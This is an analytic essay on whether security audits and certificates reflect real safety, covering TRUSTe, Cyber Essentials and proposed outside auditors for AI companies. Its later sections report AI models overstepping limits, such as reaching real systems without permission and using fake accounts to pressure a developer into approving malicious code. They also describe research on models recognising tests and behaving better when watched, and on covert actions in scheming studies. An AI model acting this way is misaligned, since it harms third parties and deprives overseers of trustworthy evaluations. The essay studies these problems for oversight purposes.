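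Heartland and Target also suffered breaches after conventional audits. In all these cases, anyone who blames the audit has to name the missing control that let the attacker in, and here they also have to show that a competent auditor would have noticed the gap. Coincidence is also quite likely. If a firm has 300 customers and each has a 5 percent chance of a serious incident in a year, the firm should expect about 15 incidents a year. The attack also doesn't help settle whether Delve wrote its customers' audit conclusions, because a company can be breached after a genuine audit or escape attack after a fabricated one.

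### Who will audit the AI companies

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (listed as SpaceX in later announcements) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to bring in outside auditors. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026).

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection in the two-page document. Each company should have:

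- controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep models from breaking into systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are working;
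- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and from the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The auditor has to do more than confirm that the controls exist. Anthropic, for example, had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. To find out whether a company's controls now work, an auditor could leave a harmless gap in a test environment, see whether a model goes through it, and time how long the staff take to notice. Someone who only wanted to finish the audit could instead read the policy on test environments and interview its author, and the accord's wording is broad enough that it could cover either approach.

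The board committee is a useful safeguard because the auditor reports to it rather than to the managers whose work is being audited. The safeguard would be stronger if the committee also hired the auditor and managers could not dismiss the auditor.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." President Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

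The companies agreed to a deadline for hiring the auditor, but not for the auditor to finish any work. They are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for the technical controls by December 31, 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for the controls, and they "will aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

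A company may therefore hire its auditor a month before it settles its own internal standards, which the auditor will use. An auditor hired this early could improve the standards by objecting to weak ones, but it could also end up helping to design the controls that it later has to judge. The White House statement confuses the job somewhat by describing the auditor as hired "to monitor model safety". Monitoring a model is continuous work and differs from giving an opinion on whether the company's own monitoring works.

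Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She argues that two companies could both keep the promise with assessments of very different rigour, and readers would not know how much to trust either. She gives the example of an evaluator who helped design the controls, agreed to a narrow scope and then wrote a favourable report. She wants minimum qualifications for auditors, openness about methods, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent review of the auditors' work.

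Desai discloses in her article that she is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited assessments of AI systems. Firms like hers would gain if the government or the industry required formal qualifications, while a small group of researchers who are very good at breaking models might struggle to get them. She acknowledges that AI audits need technical evaluators as well as assurance professionals. Her commercial interest is a reason to be careful about the remedies she proposes, but anyone can confirm the gaps she points out.

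Her remedies also don't change the most important incentive, because the AI company would still choose and pay the auditor. The card industry had approved assessors and scanning companies, and the Common Criteria had licensed labs. Such qualifications keep out incompetent firms, but they don't stop a competent firm from worrying about its next contract.

That worry could be worse in AI than in the card industry because there are so few clients. A specialist firm that audited three of the six signatories for equal fees, and had no other work, could lose a third of its income by failing one. If somebody exposed a false pass, the most the firm could lose in fees would be all three contracts, so L would be only three times F, and the chance of discovery would have to exceed one in three to deter the firm. A large accounting firm with thousands of other clients would have much more to lose from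 a scandal, but it might know less about how models misbehave.

The six companies have also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. At those meetings, they could agree to copy parts of the Gujarat scheme by paying into a common fund, letting a neutral body assign the auditors, and having a second evaluator repeat some of the tests. The four layers allow this but don't require it.

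### Talking to an outside evaluator

Payment is only one way a company can influence an auditor. An outside auditor also depends on the company's staff, who know which tests went badly, which safeguards are switched off and which questions to ask. If staff are afraid to talk, even an auditor with guaranteed pay will learn less.

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute that partly concerns contact with an outside evaluator (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI alleged a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR, an outside organisation that evaluates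 AI models, was part of the job, and that the company had described the problem as the manner of that communication. The three also wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Both accounts could be partly true. A company has good reasons to control some information, such as customer data or an unpatched security flaw, and an employee can break a reasonable rule while talking to a legitimate evaluator. A company can also apply a reasonable rule more strictly to people who pass on unwelcome news. To judge between the accounts, outsiders would need to know what the researchers told METR, whether METR was already entitled to see it, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches unrelated to safety.

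Employees elsewhere can become more cautious without knowing who was right. A researcher who is unsure what the rules allow may tell an evaluator only what a manager has approved, and the evaluator won't know what it missed. Companies could reduce this fear by agreeing in writing with each evaluator, before the work starts, on what staff may disclose, and by letting staff speak to the evaluator without a manager present.

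## What a certificate says about the company that holds it

A customer choosing a supplier usually sees only the certificate and can't tell how the company chose its auditor or whether the company's employees spoke freely to the auditor. How much more the customer should trust a certified company depends on how many bad companies would have passed the audit and on which companies applied.

### A market where buyers can't see quality

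In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained why it is hard to get a fair price for a good used car. The seller knows whether the car is a "lemon" but the buyer doesn't, so the buyer offers the price of an average car. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, which lowers the average quality of the cars on sale, and buyers then offer even less. Ross Anderson, the security researcher who later studied payment terminals with Murdoch and Bond, applied the idea to security in 2001. Most customers can't tell good security from bad, so they won't pay extra for it, and a company that invests in it struggles to earn the money back.

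Suppose a customer values data storage at $3,000 a month from a secure company and $2,000 from an insecure one. A secure company has to charge at least $2,800 to cover its costs. If half of the companies are secure, a customer who can't tell them apart will pay no more than $2,500. The secure companies then close or cut their security spending, and customers are left with the insecure service, even though they would have paid $2,800 for a secure one. With these figures, secure companies can survive unaided only if they make up at least 80 percent of the market.

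Security can be even harder to judge than a used car, because the seller may not know its quality either. Heartland's managers didn't know about the flaw in their old web form.

A certificate could solve the problem by showing customers which companies are worth $2,800, but only if insecure companies find it hard to get one.

### How much a pass should change a buyer's mind

Suppose that 70 percent of the companies in a market are secure and that all the companies apply for a certificate. 99 percent of the secure companies pass the audit, but it is so lax that 90 percent of the insecure ones pass too. Out of 1,000 companies, 693 secure ones and 270 insecure ones get the certificate. The chance that a certified company is secure is 693 out of 963, or 72 percent, compared with the 70 percent a buyer would have guessed without the certificate.

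If a stricter audit passes only 10 percent of the insecure companies, 30 of them are certified, and the chance that a certified company is secure rises to 96 percent.

Now suppose insecure companies are more eager to apply, so only half of the applicants are secure. This is adverse selection, in which worse candidates are more likely to seek a benefit.

| Applicants who are secure | Insecure applicants who pass | Chance that a certified company is secure |
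|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | 72% |
| 70% | 10% | 96% |
| 50% | 90% | 52% |
| 50% | 10% | 91% |

With the lax audit and the worse applicants, a certified company is less likely to be secure than one picked at random from the whole market. The lax audit is slightly more likely to pass a secure company than an insecure one, but the difference is too small to make up for the worse applicants. The strict audit still works quite well with the same applicants.

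The pass rate among secure companies matters much less to the buyer. If 70 percent of applicants were secure and the strict audit wrongly failed a fifth of those, a certified company would still be secure about 95 percent of the time. The mistakes would be unfair to the secure companies that failed but would hardly mislead anyone who relied on a pass.

Even the lax audit is informative about companies that fail it. In the first example, seven secure companies and 30 insecure ones fail, so a company that fails has only a 19 percent chance of being secure. But buyers rarely hear about failures, because a company can fix the problem or try another auditor.

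Whether secure or insecure companies are keener to apply depends on the certificate. A little-known company with poor security may gain more from one than a company everyone already trusts, but a careful company needs to do less work to pass. Only data can show which effect is stronger for a given certificate.

### When worse companies get the seal

In the 2000s, TRUSTe was the best-known seller of privacy seals, which websites displayed to reassure visitors. Microsoft and eBay used its seal. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) tested whether sites with a seal deserved more trust than sites without one.

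Edelman got information about websites that ordinary visitors couldn't see from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited sites automatically. The software gave each sign-up form its own email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also used separate virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and scan them for spyware. Edelman compared SiteAdvisor's ratings with TRUSTe's list of members across about half a million of the web's most popular sites.

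SiteAdvisor rated 5.4 percent of sites with the TRUSTe seal as untrustworthy (50 of 924), compared with 2.5 percent of sites without it. The gap remained when Edelman allowed for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. One site with the seal, Maxmoolah, offered "free" gifts to people who completed a series of offers. A test address given to it received 485 emails a week.

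TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices and on user complaints. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had concluded that none required a member to change anything. Members paid up to $7,999 a year, and TRUSTe earned no certification fee from sites it rejected.

A seal like this should lose its value as users learn to ignore it. Edelman suggests that it can survive for a long time if users learn slowly, because newer members benefit from the good reputation of the early ones. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy. The untrustworthy share was 1.8 percent two years later and 3.4 percent by January 2006. The last figure is below 5.4 percent because it covers all members, including those outside the list of popular sites. Edelman had no record of how sites behaved in the 1990s, so he assumed that they had always behaved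 as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them.

A competing privacy seal, BBBOnLine, did better, with three untrustworthy sites among its 287. At the rate for sites without the seal, about seven would have been untrustworthy, and chance alone would produce three or fewer about 7 percent of the time. This is fairly weak evidence that the seal indicated trustworthiness, and it disappeared when Edelman looked only at sites with forms or downloads.

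BBBOnLine required each applicant to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. These checks were slow, and the programme had issued only 631 certificates when Edelman wrote. It later closed to new applicants. The same organisation had a second seal that involved less scrutiny and had some 50,000 members, who were somewhat less trustworthy. A strict certificate may well give buyers more information than an easy one and still attract fewer companies.

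TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings of an early version of Edelman's study. It said that 12 percent of applicants failed, and that every site it certified had to change its policies, its practices or the site itself beforehand. It added that SiteAdvisor sometimes erred on the side of calling sites untrustworthy and was not an authority on privacy. Of four bad sites that Edelman had named, two had left the programme and a third had never joined but was on TRUSTe's member list by mistake.

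In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman answers that Maxmoolah had held its seal for at least 13 months, and that TRUSTe had wrongly listed some sites for 17 months or more. He also discloses that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which is a reason for some caution about its ratings, though the figure of 485 emails a week hardly seems a matter of opinion.

A 12 percent failure rate gives buyers little reassurance. If 30 percent of applicants were bad, and only bad applicants failed, 18 of every 30 bad applicants would still pass. The seal would then raise a buyer's estimate of the chance that a company is good from 70 percent to 80 percent at best.

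TRUSTe's claim that every site had to change could be true without contradicting Edelman. Certification might have improved every site that went through it, but those sites could still have been worse than average if they started out much worse. So certification can improve companies even if a certificate is a bad guide to which company to choose.

The two sides also disagreed about what the seal meant. TRUSTe promised that a site would disclose how it used personal data and follow its policy. Its rules didn't forbid a site to offer spyware or limit how many emails it could send. Visitors who took the seal to mean that a site was safe assumed something TRUSTe hadn't promised.

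### Owning security tools and using them

Many assessments give a company credit for having particular safeguards. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, by Angst, Block and colleagues, examined whether American hospitals with more security technology had fewer data breaches. The researchers counted up to ten technologies at each hospital, such as firewalls, encryption and fingerprint scanners. Their data covered more than 5,000 hospitals and 938 breaches from 2005 to 2013. They counted a breach at a hospital chain against each of its hospitals.

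Researchers found that hospitals with more security technology had more breaches. They tested whether breaches had led hospitals to buy the technology, and saw little sign of it. They suggest that extra technology may attract hackers by signaling that a hospital has something worth stealing.

Their main explanation is symbolic adoption, which means adopting a practice for appearance or to satisfy a requirement, without making it part of how the organisation works. They compare it to a homeowner who puts up an alarm company's sticker without buying the alarm. For example, a hospital might install a network monitoring system and never train anyone to respond to its alerts.

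The researchers inferred which hospitals did this from a statistical model, rather than observing it directly. The model sorted hospitals into two groups by how their chance of a breach changed over the nine years. The researchers labelled one group symbolic adopters and the other substantive adopters, then checked whether the groups differed in the ways that theories of organisations predict. Hospitals in the symbolic group tended to be older, smaller, run for profit and part of smaller chains. The researchers had also expected teaching hospitals to be symbolic adopters, but they mostly weren't.

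In the symbolic group, more security technology was associated with a risk of a breach that grew over time. In the substantive group, the risk rose for about a year and then levelled off. The researchers conclude that security technology takes at least a year to become useful, as staff learn to work with it. The benefit was modest, since the risk in the substantive group never fell.

This is partly circular because the model used breaches to form the groups, so we should expect one group to have a worse record of breaches. The hospitals' other characteristics give some independent support, but a small, old hospital could be easier to breach because it has old computers and little money. The delay is also uncertain. The data contain nine breaches for 2005 and 202 for 2006, and 2005 was the first year of the public list that supplied most of the breaches. Angst and colleagues say that leaving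 out 2005 made no meaningful difference.

If the model is right, the symbolic group must also be small, at most about one hospital in 18. By 2013, in the model, symbolic adopters' chance of a breach was 38 percentage points higher than the other group's, but only about 2 percent of all hospitals had a breach that year.

The study covers technologies rather than certificates, but it is still a reason to be wary of relying on an inventory. A buyer who learns that a supplier owns eight security products doesn't know whether anyone there uses them properly.

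### The best evidence for a certificate

Cyber Essentials, a certificate that the UK government launched in 2014, has a better case than most. British intelligence had investigated attacks on several large organisations and judged that the attackers were capable but had used fairly ordinary techniques. Any one of them would have failed if the victim had properly applied one or more of five controls:

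- firewalls that block unnecessary connections from the internet;
- secure settings on computers and network devices;
- limits on who can use which accounts;
- protection against malicious software;
- prompt security updates.

Other experts suggested many more controls, but the designers kept to these five because each addition would make certification harder and more expensive, according to the National Cyber Security Centre's brochure *Cyber Essentials* (2025). They also limited the scheme to attacks made over the internet with publicly known tools, which the centre compares to a thief trying a front door to see whether it's unlocked. The certificate doesn't cover a determined attacker who has chosen a particular victim.

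For the basic Cyber Essentials certificate, an organisation answers a questionnaire, a board member signs it, and an outside assessor reviews the answers. For the Plus certificate, someone also tests a sample of the organisation's systems. Both certificates last a year. In the year to March 2025, assessors issued 37,298 basic certificates and 11,950 Plus certificates.

Only 1.1 percent of applicants for Cyber Essentials fail. If 30 percent of applicants were insecure, the certificate could raise a buyer's estimate that a company is secure from 70 percent to 71 percent at most. But applicants know the questions in advance and can repair their systems before they answer. One large company told the scheme's official evaluators that Cyber Essentials had drawn its attention to 500 or 600 machines nearing the end of their lives. We can't tell from the low failure rate alone whether the test is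 easy or applicants prepare for it.

There is decent evidence that the controls themselves work. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) cites research from 2015 in which the five controls dealt with 99 percent of 200 weaknesses that an attacker could exploit over the internet. In a later study of 20 small and medium-sized companies, the controls fully dealt with 69 percent of 137 weaknesses and partly with another 29 percent. These studies assess the controls working as intended, though, and a certified company may not keep them working all year.

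Organisations with Cyber Essentials certification are 92 percent less likely to make a claim on their cyber insurance than organisations without it. Clark, the UK's cyber security minister, cited the insurance data in October 2024, telling an audience that the government had always believed in the scheme but "we can now prove" that it improves security (*Cyber Essentials 10 years on*).

### What selection could explain

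The 92 percent figure isn't proof, because certified and uncertified organisations probably differ in other ways. An organisation that bothers to get a certificate may also train its staff and keep good backups.

Suppose careful organisations have a 1 percent chance of making a claim each year, careless ones have a 5 percent chance, and the certificate doesn't change either. If 90 percent of certified organisations are careful but only half of the others are, the certified ones will make 53 percent fewer claims. For the difference to reach 92 percent, careless organisations would have to be more than 12 times as likely to claim as careful ones, even if every certified organisation was careful and every other one careless. So carefulness alone probably can't explain the whole difference.

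The insurance itself could explain some of the rest. Anne W's *A decade of Cyber Essentials* attributes the figure to the provider of the free policy that many organisations get with their certificate. An earlier version, 80 percent, compared certified organisations with uncertified ones that had the same policy. If the uncertified ones had to buy it, they may have done so because they expected trouble, whereas the certified ones got it regardless. Some certified organisations also told Pye Tait Consulting that they already had a larger policy, and they might well claim on that instead.

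The free policy covers up to £25,000 and is only for organisations with a turnover below £20 million, so the claims are weak evidence about large companies. *Cyber Liability Insurance*, published by IASME, which runs the scheme, adds that the policy doesn't cover money stolen electronically, so a business that lost its savings to a fraudster might not appear in the claims. The NCSC's publications don't give the number of claims or policies, so outsiders can't work out how much of the difference might be luck.

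The official evaluation can't show whether the certificate protects organisations, because it didn't measure attacks. Pye Tait Consulting, which carried it out, explains that many organisations rarely suffer attacks and may not want to admit to them. The firm instead surveyed 606 organisations that had held the certificate and 516 that never had. Of the first group, 82 percent were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. But the organisations without a certificate were about as confident in their own security, so confidence is a poor measure of protection.

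The survey does contain some evidence of selection. It asked certified organisations how far they would have put each control in place without the scheme, on a scale from 1 to 10, and the averages ranged from 8.4 to 9.2. If those answers are accurate, the certificate mostly went to organisations that were already careful. The evaluators suspect that some overrated themselves, which is plausible, since several described weaknesses they had found only while preparing for certification.

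A certificate that careful companies tend to get can help customers choose a safe supplier, even if it never made any company safer. But a government that wants to make certification compulsory needs the certificate to cause the improvement. If it only identifies careful companies, requiring every company to get one will prevent no attacks, and customers will no longer be able to use it to tell which companies are careful.

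Compulsory certification also gives better evidence, because the companies didn't choose whether to be certified. St James's Place, a large British pensions company, asked its network of more than 2,800 independent businesses to get Cyber Essentials Plus. One of its directors says in the NCSC's brochure that security incidents fell by around 80 percent. Self-selection can't easily explain that drop, but the company had no comparison group, and the brochure doesn't give the number of incidents or describe what else changed.

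Selection can also make a certificate look worse than it is. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) interviews the same organisations in successive years. Those that had suffered an incident with a real impact were more likely to have improved on all five Cyber Essentials controls by the next interview. A study that compared the past breaches of certified and uncertified companies could therefore count a breach that led a company to get certified as a failure of the certificate.

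Cyber Essentials probably does prevent some common attacks. We can see how the five controls would stop them, and the insurance figures support this. The true effect is probably smaller than 92 percent, and nobody has measured it properly. The scheme's modest aims are part of its strength, but its promoters sometimes claim more. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme* page says it helps protect against "almost all cyber threats", while the official evaluation says it doesn't address more advanced, targeted attacks.

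Buyers seem to be more cautious. Organisations in the evaluation that checked their suppliers' security spent about four and a half hours on each supplier without a certificate. They estimated that a basic certificate cut that time by 22 percent and a Plus certificate by 32 percent, which seems a sensible amount of trust to place in a certificate. They might also be wary of assuming that a more elaborate certificate covers the basics. Among 53 organisations that had ISO 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, 42 percent said they met only some of the five controls.

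### When every AI developer has the same certificate

Suppose all the large AI developers get certified to ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that lets each company choose its own tests and pass marks. A hospital choosing between models from two of them can't tell from the certificates which is safer, though it may reasonably think a little better of both developers.

The certificates could still have done some good. Preparing for the audit might have led each developer to find forgotten systems or make somebody responsible for incidents, as with the company that noticed its ageing machines. A developer that lost its certificate would also stand out. But a buyer choosing between certified developers has to look at what differs between them, such as which products the audit covered, what the auditor found wrong and how long the repairs took. Certifiers could publish these details or, as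 Cyber Essentials does, offer a harder level with independent testing.

Buyers might learn more from certificates when choosing among the many smaller companies that sell AI products, since some will have one and others won't. Adverse selection is also a bigger danger among these companies, because an unknown start-up may badly need a certificate to win its first large contract, while a famous developer can rely on its reputation. If the start-up can get one in days, as Delve promised its customers, the certificate may be no better a guide than TRUSTe's seal.

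### What it would take to test an AI certificate

To find out whether an AI certificate means anything, researchers would have to compare incidents at certified and uncertified companies. They would first need to define an incident in a way that doesn't depend on the company's own judgement, for example as an AI agent deleting a customer's files or sending private data to a stranger. They would also need to know how heavily customers used each product, because more use creates more chances for an incident. And they would need the date of each certificate and each incident, so they don't blame a certificate for problems that came before it.

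Certified companies may also keep better logs and so notice more of their own failures. If researchers counted only the incidents that companies reported, careful companies could look worse than careless ones. Testers could avoid this bias by attacking certified and uncertified products without warning the companies, much as SiteAdvisor's software signed up to websites with and without a seal.

A study of this kind needs a lot of companies. Suppose that 5 percent of uncertified companies have a serious incident each year, and that certification cuts this to 2.5 percent. Researchers would need about 900 certified and 900 uncertified companies to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference within a year. The half-dozen largest developers are too few for such a study, but there may be enough companies that build products on their models.

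Unannounced test attacks would give results sooner than counting serious incidents, because the attacks succeed more often than such incidents occur. If 20 percent of attacks worked on uncertified products and 10 percent on certified ones, about 200 attempts on each group would be enough to detect the difference. The testers would have to spread the attempts over many products, since a product that resists one attack is more likely to resist the next.

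Insurers could help too. The company behind AIUC-1 ties its certificate to insurance, so it should in time have records of claims. An insurer would have to publish how many policies and claims it has, and sell certified and uncertified companies the same cover on the same terms, to avoid the problems with the Cyber Essentials figure. Claims would still leave out many harms to people who aren't the insurer's customers.

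The best way to deal with selection bias is to choose at random who gets certified. The NCSC says that a government programme has given 554 small organisations free help with Cyber Essentials. A similar programme for small AI companies could invite more applicants than it could afford to help and choose among them by lottery. Researchers could then follow both the companies that were chosen and those that weren't, and attribute any lasting difference to the help and the certificate.

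A trial like that could measure only harms that happen fairly often. If none of the companies' products had ever helped anyone make a weapon, the count would be zero in both groups, however effective the certificate was.

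## Where AI differs from information security

Nobody can run a trial of whether a certificate prevents a disaster that has never happened. Anyone who wants to predict how well the checks on AI companies will work therefore has to argue partly from precedent. The argument from information security goes like this:

1. Outsiders can't observe the property they care about, which is whether a model will do serious harm.
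2. Companies earn rewards for what outsiders can observe.
3. The checks on AI companies resemble security audits.
4. So AI companies will look safer than they are, as many certified companies did.

AI audits may still be useful, since some security certificates, such as Cyber Essentials, probably prevent attacks. The argument also depends on how similar the AI and information security industries are.

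### How well the premises hold

Outsiders can observe more of an AI model than customers could see of Heartland's network. Anyone can question a chatbot, whereas a customer who tried to break into Heartland's web form would have been committing a crime. But questioning a model shows only how it behaves when questioned. Before Claude Mythos 5 was released in June, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly set an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR concluded that it needed more hard tasks to set a limit.

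The developer may not be able to observe the property either, just as Heartland's managers didn't know about the flaw in their web form. An AI company can honestly disclose everything it believes about its model and still be wrong.

The premise about rewards is harder to test. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply to a critic in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, lists steps that helped safety and cost the company money, including supporting the California AI law SB 53, delaying a Mythos model, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and filtering biology questions strictly. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial, though he thinks that in several cases other considerations forced Anthropic to act as it did. Amodei grants that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each step.

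Most of these steps were public, so Anthropic could get credit for them. The filters are a better test of the premise, because customers notice when a filter blocks a legitimate question but can't tell whether it stops the dangerous ones. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading, for security professionals, of the company's own report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological dangers that it hadn't noticed earlier. That fits the premise's prediction that hidden safeguards will get too little attention, but the premise doesn't predict that the company would disclose the gap publicly.

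Certificates such as ISO/IEC 42001 closely resemble security audits, while the reviews that METR writes resemble them less. A payment-card assessor checks a company against a list and reports whether it passed. METR's reviewers read the company's argument that its models are safe, and they can publish their disagreements with it. Still, the company invites the evaluator and decides what it can see, so even an evaluator that could do without the fee depends on the company for access.

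### No agreed standard, and few failures to count

PCI DSS has faults, but a company and its assessor can look up what it requires. No comparable standard exists for assessing whether an AI model might escape human control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is therefore too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to prove or disprove. For example, companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training made the model safer or just taught it to do well on those tests.

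A company can also revise its own standard. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for two of the dangers it covers, automated AI research and new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic disclosed both changes and may have had good reasons for them. But a reader comparing the August report with the previous one has to account for changes in the thresholds as well as in the models.

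Some security specialists expect AI to follow the path that software took. *On AI Security* (2026), a post on Schneier's blog, quotes a report on how software security moved over 30 years from attacking finished programs, to analysing their code and design, to standards for the process of building them. The report's summary says a similar move will "probably" work for AI, but AI will still have no "security meter". Experience with checklists suggests some caution about process standards, because auditors turn to process partly when they can't measure the result.

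Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, argues that AI developers are wrong to start from scratch. Engineers who build nuclear plants and aircraft controls already have methods for showing that a system is safe enough. They specify where and how the system will operate, list the ways it could cause harm there, decide how much risk of each harm is tolerable, and produce evidence that the actual risk is lower. In a 2023 paper on risk assessment for AI-based systems, Khlaaf proposed borrowing the "operational design domain" from self-driving cars. This is a written statement of the conditions a system is meant to handle, such as motorways in daylight. Khlaaf argues that without one, nobody can say what a test result implies about safety.

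Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West went further in a 2025 paper on AI in national security. They accused AI companies of "safety revisionism", which means replacing established terms and methods with vaguer ones of their own and so lowering safety standards. They argued that the public should decide, through democratic institutions, how much risk to human life is acceptable. Anthropic rates its risk as "low", whereas the US nuclear regulator has long used a numerical benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation.

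Khlaaf's case is strongest when a model has a definite use, such as reading scans or choosing military targets. The experts Microsoft consulted on gene editing and nanoscience also found risks easier to assess once the use was known. The case is weaker for a general model whose users keep finding new uses. The engineers' numbers also depend on long records of how pumps and valves fail. Khlaaf can reply that nobody should use a model where lives depend on it unless someone can produce the evidence.

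Part of the method also seems to carry over to a developer's own use of its models. Anthropic's report treats internal and external use separately and divides the threats from internal use into reversible and irreversible ones, as a safety engineer might begin by doing. But the report does not use a tolerable level of risk set by someone outside Anthropic.

Such a level would be hard to estimate from experience anyway. Verizon could study nearly 300 card breaches, but no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind these reports assess. If ten frontier models had each run for a year without one, that record would still be compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a yearly risk of up to 26 percent per model. The record would be even weaker evidence about next year's more capable models.

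Near misses are more common, and they help. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions outside the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested its hacking ability. These actions affected real people and organisations. In one run, the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. The sample implies a rate between 11 and 35 percent for runs like these. But AISI had asked the model to break into a simulated network, with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off, so that figure doesn't give a rate for ordinary use.

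### Models that recognise a test

A firewall works the same whether or not an auditor is watching, but an AI model may not. People often perform better when they are watched, and TSA screeners scored better on local tests that airports had trouble keeping secret. Engineers can design machines to do the same. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars recognised emissions tests and cut pollution during them. An AI model may recognise a test without anyone having programmed it to, because tests tend to look different from real work. If it then behaves differently, testers don't learn how it behaves in real work.

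Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They gave leading models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The best performer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that if given one test and one real conversation, it would rate the test as more test-like 83 percent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Both people and models identified tests more easily when an AI agent was carrying out a task than when the test was a chat. Because the researchers asked the models directly, the results don't show how often a model considers the question unprompted, or whether its answer changes its behavior.

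*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, addressed that question more directly. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against covert actions, such as secretly withholding information a user needs. Across 26 kinds of test, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions less likely, so they couldn't rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

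Simple arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Let m be the rate at which a model misbehaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and r the share of tests it recognises. If it always behaves well in the tests it recognises, then

observed rate = m × (1 − r)

A model that misbehaves 4 percent of the time, but behaves well in the 90 percent of tests it recognises, will have a measured rate of 0.4 percent. Test recognition could explain all of o3's improvement only if the trained model recognised the test, and behaved well as a result, in about 97 percent of the cases where it would otherwise have acted covertly. That share seems too high, so the training probably did some good. But if the model recognised half of the tests, its rate outside testing would be 0.8 percent, twice the measured rate.

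By 2026 the problem had become a dispute between Anthropic and AISI, a government tester. After the incident with Mythos 5, both found it the most aggressive of the models they tested. They disagreed about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). One explanation is better training, and the other is that the newer models were more aware of being tested. Either would produce the same scores, so the scores alone can't show which is right. Anthropic's August report lists among its limitations the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes.

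Tests can also mislead when a model is told that real systems are simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers the four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems. The testers thought they were running an exercise, and the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet. The models' behaviour under those instructions is therefore uncertain evidence of what they would do if they knew the systems were real.

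### What is easier to check in AI

Millions of businesses handle card payments, while only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment, covering the same month at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, of the risks from AI agents working inside each company. A few dozen skilled evaluators could plausibly monitor all the companies training these models, but no group that size could do the same for card security. Having so few clients also makes an evaluator more dependent on each one.

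AI tests are easy to repeat, and they leave records that people can search again. When Anthropic first looked for cases like the ones above, it scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three. It had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth case, and discovered them in August only because it was gathering files to share with METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those, and the search found no other case as serious.

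The scan was more thorough than any search an assessor could have made of Target's network. It also rediscovered all four known incidents, which is a useful check on its sensitivity, although a scan that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. Preparing the files for an outsider's request also exposed the gap before the outsider had examined anything.

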